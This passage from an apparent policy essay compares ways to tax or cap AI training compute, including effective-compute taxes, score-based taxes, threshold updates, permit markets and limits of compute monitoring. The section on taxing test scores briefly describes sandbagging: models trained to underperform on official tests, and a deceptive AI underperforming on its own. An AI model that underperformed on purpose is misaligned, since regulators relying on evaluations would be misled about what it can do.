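However, the formula is very sensitive to small errors. With α at 0.15, underestimating L − E by 10% roughly doubles the effective compute and therefore the tax. The curve is also least reliable for the largest models, because nobody has trained a model with the old recipe at the scale needed to match them, so the office would have to extrapolate.

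Loss also misses most of the improvement that comes after pre-training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that fine-tuning and other later steps can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Those figures predate the heavy use of post-training to teach models to reason. A tax based on pre-training loss would encourage developers to shift even more effort to later stages.

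The developer would hold nearly all the evidence, including its training methods and data. If it disputed a bill, it could question the choice of text, the reference recipe or the fitted curve. The tax office could reply only with information the developer had supplied or with expensive training runs of its own.

Heim and Koessler consider effective compute promising and suggest that a standardized version could become the "GDP per capita" of AI. But they advise regulators not to use it yet. Researchers don't agree on which kind of performance to measure, at what stage, or with what prompting. Outside checks may require confidential information, and publishing the results could show competitors how far a company's algorithms have advanced. They think effective compute currently works best inside companies, which can use it to decide when a model needs safety testing. A rough estimate is good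 enough for that purpose, but companies would probably challenge a tax bill based on one in court.

Timing is another weakness. A developer can count operations before training starts, but it can't measure the finished model's performance until it has spent the money. It would have to guess its tax when deciding whether to train.

### Taxing test scores

Test scores would also capture post-training, and outside organizations already collect them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests on one scale. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI. On single-field versions of the index, Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

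These differences would be expensive under a tax on effective compute. Suppose that 14 points equal a year of progress at the frontier, and that effective compute grows 13.5-fold in that year, as in the earlier example. Each point then represents about 20% more effective compute. If the field versions use the same scale, Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software would make its bill three times as high under the mathematics version as under the software version. OpenAI would argue for the software index, and Anthropic would have good reason to oppose it.

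The conversion from points to compute is uncertain. A year's rise in ability at the frontier equals a 26-fold increase in effective compute under Ho, Denain and colleagues' average estimate of how much ability extra compute adds, but a 98-fold increase under their estimate from one family of Llama models. A tax office would have to defend its choice of estimate.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's results. One tester might give the model only the question, while another might add worked examples and let it reason at length. A developer could reasonably ask for the plainer setup, and the tax office could reasonably object that customers will use whatever setup works best. The office would also have to keep replacing tests as models approached full marks, and link the new ones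 to the old scale.

A tax based on test scores gives developers a reason to make their models score lower. If each point raises the bill by 20%, scoring four points lower would cut it by about half. Heim and Koessler describe several ways to do this, such as choosing tests that produce low scores or training a model to perform poorly on the official tests while keeping the underlying skill. They add that a deceptive AI model could underperform without the developer intending it.

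Companies want high scores to attract customers and investors, which would limit the problem for models on sale, especially if the law required companies to submit the version they sell. But a company doesn't need to attract customers with a model it keeps for its own research. If AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors, a government trying to slow progress would most need to assess these internal models correctly.

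### How other laws update their numbers

Governments already adjust many tax rates and technical limits over time. The US excise on crude oil that helps fund hazardous waste cleanup rises with consumer prices. The federal gasoline tax is not indexed and has stayed at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, so inflation has cut its real value by more than half. Indexing works well for inflation because official statisticians publish a price index every month, and disputes about its accuracy usually concern a percentage point or so. Indexing a tax to algorithmic progress would be harder because the high estimate of that progress is 25 times the low one.

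Canada set its national carbon price in advance, raising it from 20 Canadian dollars a tonne in 2019 to 80 dollars in 2024. That was about 32% a year, a steep rise for a tax, but a charge per operation would have had to rise 243-fold over the same five years to keep up with a threefold annual gain from better algorithms. A schedule in law spares a government from estimating progress every year, but a later government can still cancel it. In 2025, the Canadian government ended the charge on consumers' fuel after it became unpopular.

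A tax that used a technical definition would invite companies to redesign their products to avoid it, as Nvidia did with US limits on chip exports. The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded both a performance limit and a limit on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then built the H800, which had slower links and fell outside the rules, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The government closed this gap in October 2023, a year after the first rules, by dropping the limit on links and adding one based on a chip's performance relative to its size. A one-year delay matters more for AI than for gasoline because training costs can fall several-fold in that time.

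The closest precedent is Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The article also requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. One possible reason it lists is algorithmic improvement, the same trend that undermines a compute tax.

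So far the Commission hasn't used this power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. In September the threshold was still 10²⁵, which reflected the technology of 2023, and tens of models were about to cross it.

Adjusting the threshold is difficult partly because it could reasonably move in either direction. If it had tracked a fixed level of ability for two and a half years, it would have fallen to about 6 × 10²³ operations, assuming efficiency tripled each year. Tracking the largest training runs over the same period, assuming their compute grew 4.5-fold a year, would have raised it to about 4 × 10²⁶, almost 700 times as high.

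### Who moves the number, and which way

A law can require a regulator to update a threshold, or it can contain a formula that updates it automatically. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The EU set a fixed number that a regulator must update, as did a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Heim and Koessler think that a regulator should be able to override even a formula, because it can't account for new evidence about which models are dangerous. They want regulators to review the threshold at least every couple of months.

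They would lower a threshold because better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute. But they treat the rate of algorithmic progress as only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society might get better at handling a given ability, or AI might help defenders more than attackers. The threshold should rise if experience shows that models above it are mostly harmless. It might also rise to spare small developers, since falling costs bring more of them within its scope each year.

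Cheaper hardware matters for that last purpose, but Heim and Koessler otherwise see no reason to adjust for it, because a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is as capable and as risky whatever the chips cost. They suspect that the AI Act's reference to hardware efficiency rests on a misunderstanding. A percentage tax, by contrast, works through the price, so it weakens as chips get cheaper. A government that copied a well-designed threshold rule into such a tax would correct for only one of the two trends, leaving out cheaper hardware.

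A tax can also keep pressure on the largest developers while sparing small ones, two aims that would require moving a single threshold in opposite directions. The rate per operation can rise while the exemption for small developers grows.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue more firmly for raising the EU threshold. They say that tracking a fixed ability is increasingly hard, and that the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Regulators couldn't examine every model above the current threshold. The study's confidence intervals for how many models would have crossed it by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

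Erben and colleagues also warn that developers can manipulate every method of updating the threshold. If a formula ties it to the largest training run, the leading company can influence it by choosing what to disclose. If reviews happen on fixed dates, companies can time their announcements and training runs around them. They lean toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which can react quickly but may surprise developers with new obligations. Because a training run takes two to six months, they suggest publishing a non-binding forecast of future thresholds.

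Unexpected changes do more harm in a tax than in a reporting rule. A developer halfway through a $100 million run can write an extra safety report, but a new 350% tax at that point could stop the project. The practical compromise would be to fix the rate when a run begins and let the expert body change it only for later runs, although developers would then rush to start before each increase.

### Can a US agency set the rate?

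Under current US law, Congress can let an agency set the rate of a tax. In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about the contributions that telecommunications companies make to a universal service fund. The group Consumers' Research argued that these contributions were taxes, and that a tax law must contain a numeric cap, a fixed rate or something equivalent. The Court rejected that rule and applied its usual test for powers that Congress hands to agencies, which requires a law to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority.

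Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, quotes the Court's observation that the stricter rule would have cast doubt on many existing laws, because Congress has often let agencies raise revenue without specifying a cap or rate. Three of the nine justices disagreed. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a dissent that the legislature must set a tax's rate.

A law that told an agency to offset measured gains in algorithmic efficiency would therefore have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, provided it stated the tax's purpose and the limits of the agency's authority. Congress could reduce the legal risk by writing the formula into the law, so that the agency only measured the inputs, and by setting a maximum rate. The Court doesn't require a maximum, but one would help if a future majority adopted Gorsuch's view. A useful maximum would have to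 be enormous, though, and Congress might be less willing than the courts to accept one.

Developers could still challenge the factor itself. Courts overturn agency decisions that lack a reasonable basis in the evidence, and since 2024 they have not deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. If Congress used "effective compute" without defining it, judges would have to decide whether it refers to loss, test scores or something else. A company that disputes a federal excise tax generally has to pay at least part of it before suing for a refund. The case can take years, and the agency would have to keep publishing new factors on the disputed basis until it ended.

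### Charging for operations, on a schedule

The alternatives count raw operations instead of effective compute. Erben and colleagues would rather have regulators calculate that count from the chips used and their running time than from the size of the model and its training data, because developers guard the model and data details more closely and cloud companies could help confirm the hardware figures.

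The two methods usually agree within a factor of 2, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. With full information, the difference can be much smaller. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. A tax office could accept a disagreement of that size, and the dispute would be about recorded facts. Erben and colleagues recommend an official margin of error.

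A fixed charge per operation does better than a percentage tax because it grows relative to the price as hardware gets cheaper. Congress could strengthen it by writing yearly increases into the law. Suppose the charge starts at 25% of today's price per operation and doubles every year, while hardware improves 1.5-fold and algorithms threefold each year. The table shows the lag for a developer with a fixed budget.

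| Time since the tax began | Charge as a share of the hardware price | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 1.8 months |
| One year | 75% | 4.5 months |
| Two years | 225% | 9.4 months |
| Three years | 675% | 16.3 months |

This schedule slows the yearly decline in the cost of a given ability from a factor of 4.5 toward a factor of 1.5, but doesn't stop it. It produces a growing lag however fast algorithms improve. After three years, the lag is about nine months if algorithms improve tenfold a year and about 22 months if they improve twofold. The government never has to publish an estimate that a court could overturn, and developers know the rate years ahead. Monthly increases of about 6% would avoid a rush to train at the end of each year.

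The drawback is that the schedule can't adjust to changes in the pace of progress. The charge would keep doubling needlessly if progress stalled, and only a new law could correct the rate if progress sped up.

A schedule can also limit compute directly. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes keeping the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. That is a factor of about 1.6 (10^0.2) a year, compared with about 4.5 for recent frontier models. The proposal deliberately leaves the measure of growth open, but suggests the total number of operations used to train a model. That measure would not count algorithmic gains. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, effective compute could still grow almost fivefold a year. To keep effective compute within the target, developers would have to cut their raw compute nearly in half each year.

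### Caps with tradable permits

A government could cap the total compute used for the largest training runs and require developers to hold permits for their share, which they could buy and sell. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes such a system for training runs that a regulator classes as high-stakes. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the system, and revenue from auctioning permits could pay for audits and testing in countries that lack them.

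Christoph uses the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005, as a model. Regulators at first issued too many permits, and prices crashed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions from the industries it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. Christoph acknowledges that compute, unlike carbon emissions, isn't itself a harm, and that developers might split a large run into pieces to stay below the threshold.

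A cap handles two of the trends that erode a tax, growing budgets and improving chips. If developers' budgets triple in a year and chips improve 1.5-fold, developers will want 4.5 times as much compute. A constant cap prevents that, so they bid up the price of permits. If they spend their whole budgets, permits reach 350% of the hardware price after one year and about 9,000% after three. A legislature would need the same rates under the earlier schedule for holding the cost of an ability constant, but under a cap the market sets them without anyone forecasting chip prices or budgets. The incentive to move to untaxed chips is equally strong, so a cap needs the same monitoring as a tax.

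Christoph's permit system caps compute, but the article doesn't discuss the falling amount of compute needed for a given ability. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the effective compute behind the largest models can triple every year under a constant cap. To prevent this, the regulator could cut the cap to a third of its size each year, or require more permits per operation from developers with more efficient methods, much as Christoph's system does for those with weaker safeguards. Either change would require an estimate of algorithmic progress, so the regulator would still face the problem of measuring it.

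*AI Cap-and-Trade*, the January 2026 proposal by Bornstein and Bedi, would do even less to slow the frontier. It applies only to running models, because they consider a cap on development harsh, unrealistic and harmful to research. The government would hand out allowances free of charge according to this formula:

allowances = the company's operations × benchmark power per operation × an adjustment factor

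If the adjustment factor is 1, a company whose chips match the benchmark gets enough allowances however much it runs them. The formula therefore sets an energy-efficiency standard without capping total use. A company with chips twice as efficient as the benchmark gets twice the allowances it needs and can sell the surplus. If its future allowances depend on how much it runs its chips, as the formula implies, running them more gives it more allowances to sell.

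Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would run fewer operations under their system, but the proof assumes that each company receives a fixed number of allowances. Suppose an operation costs a, the allowance for it costs b, and errors are proportional to x^(−k) when the company runs x operations. The best number of operations then drops from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), exactly as it would under a tax of b per operation. If allowances grow with use, the result no longer follows for a company that beats the benchmark.

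A cap could still slow algorithmic progress indirectly if it left researchers with too little compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tested this by cataloging past inventions and counting how many a developer could have made under caps of different sizes. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps set at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used for frontier models in 2025 might still slow it. A cap on all of a developer's compute would affect research more than Christoph's cap, which covers only high-stakes runs and not smaller experiments. In the earlier calculation based on Cunningham and colleagues' model, halting the growth of experimental compute eventually cut the yearly algorithmic gain from threefold toward 1.4-fold.

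The next table compares the designs in the long run. It shows the factor by which frontier models' effective compute would grow each year if developers' budgets triple and hardware improves 1.5-fold every year, and the policy doesn't affect algorithmic research.

| Policy | Algorithms improve 2-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a constant percentage tax | 9 | 13.5 | 45 |
| Fixed charge per operation | 6 | 9 | 30 |
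| Training compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year | 3.2 | 4.8 | 16 |
| Charge per operation that doubles every year | 3 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Constant cap on operations | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Cap that shrinks to a third every year | 0.7 | 1 | 3.3 |

A constant cap is the strongest design that doesn't require an estimate of algorithmic progress. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the frontier grows faster under that cap than it would with no policy if algorithms improved only twofold a year.

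### When a dangerous model fits on ordinary chips

All these designs assume that the government can find and measure the computing. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that algorithmic progress may eventually make this impossible. The paper is about whether governments could still halt dangerous AI development if they decided to, not about taxes. It proposes banning training runs above a compute threshold and moving all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers.

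Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold a year. This undermines the plan because governments have to lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous models, and because training one eventually takes too few chips for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett writes, control based on compute would probably be infeasible. The paper rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because researchers would still know the published methods.

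We can roughly estimate how soon this might happen. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, and a consumer chip sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. The chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year, so it would need about 3,200 years to train the model. If consumer chips improve 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, one chip could do the training in a year a little over five years from now. If algorithms instead improve 20-fold a year, which is Scher's guess for matching an existing ability, the wait is less than two and a half years. If they improve 1.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues report for small models, it is about ten years. A single chip may lack the memory for such a model, and trends this steep may not last.

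Barnett's paper concludes that governments would probably need some limits on AI research, as well as on compute, to restrain progress for more than a few months. Ideally, these limits would target work that makes AI more capable in general. One way to enforce them is to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so a secret program that recruited them might attract notice. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and the approach would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

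A tax would become hard to enforce earlier than Barnett's ban would. Developers would save money by training on chips that the tax office doesn't know about, and they would save more the more closely the tax rate followed algorithmic progress. A few hundred unregistered chips may be enough for such training years before a single chip is.
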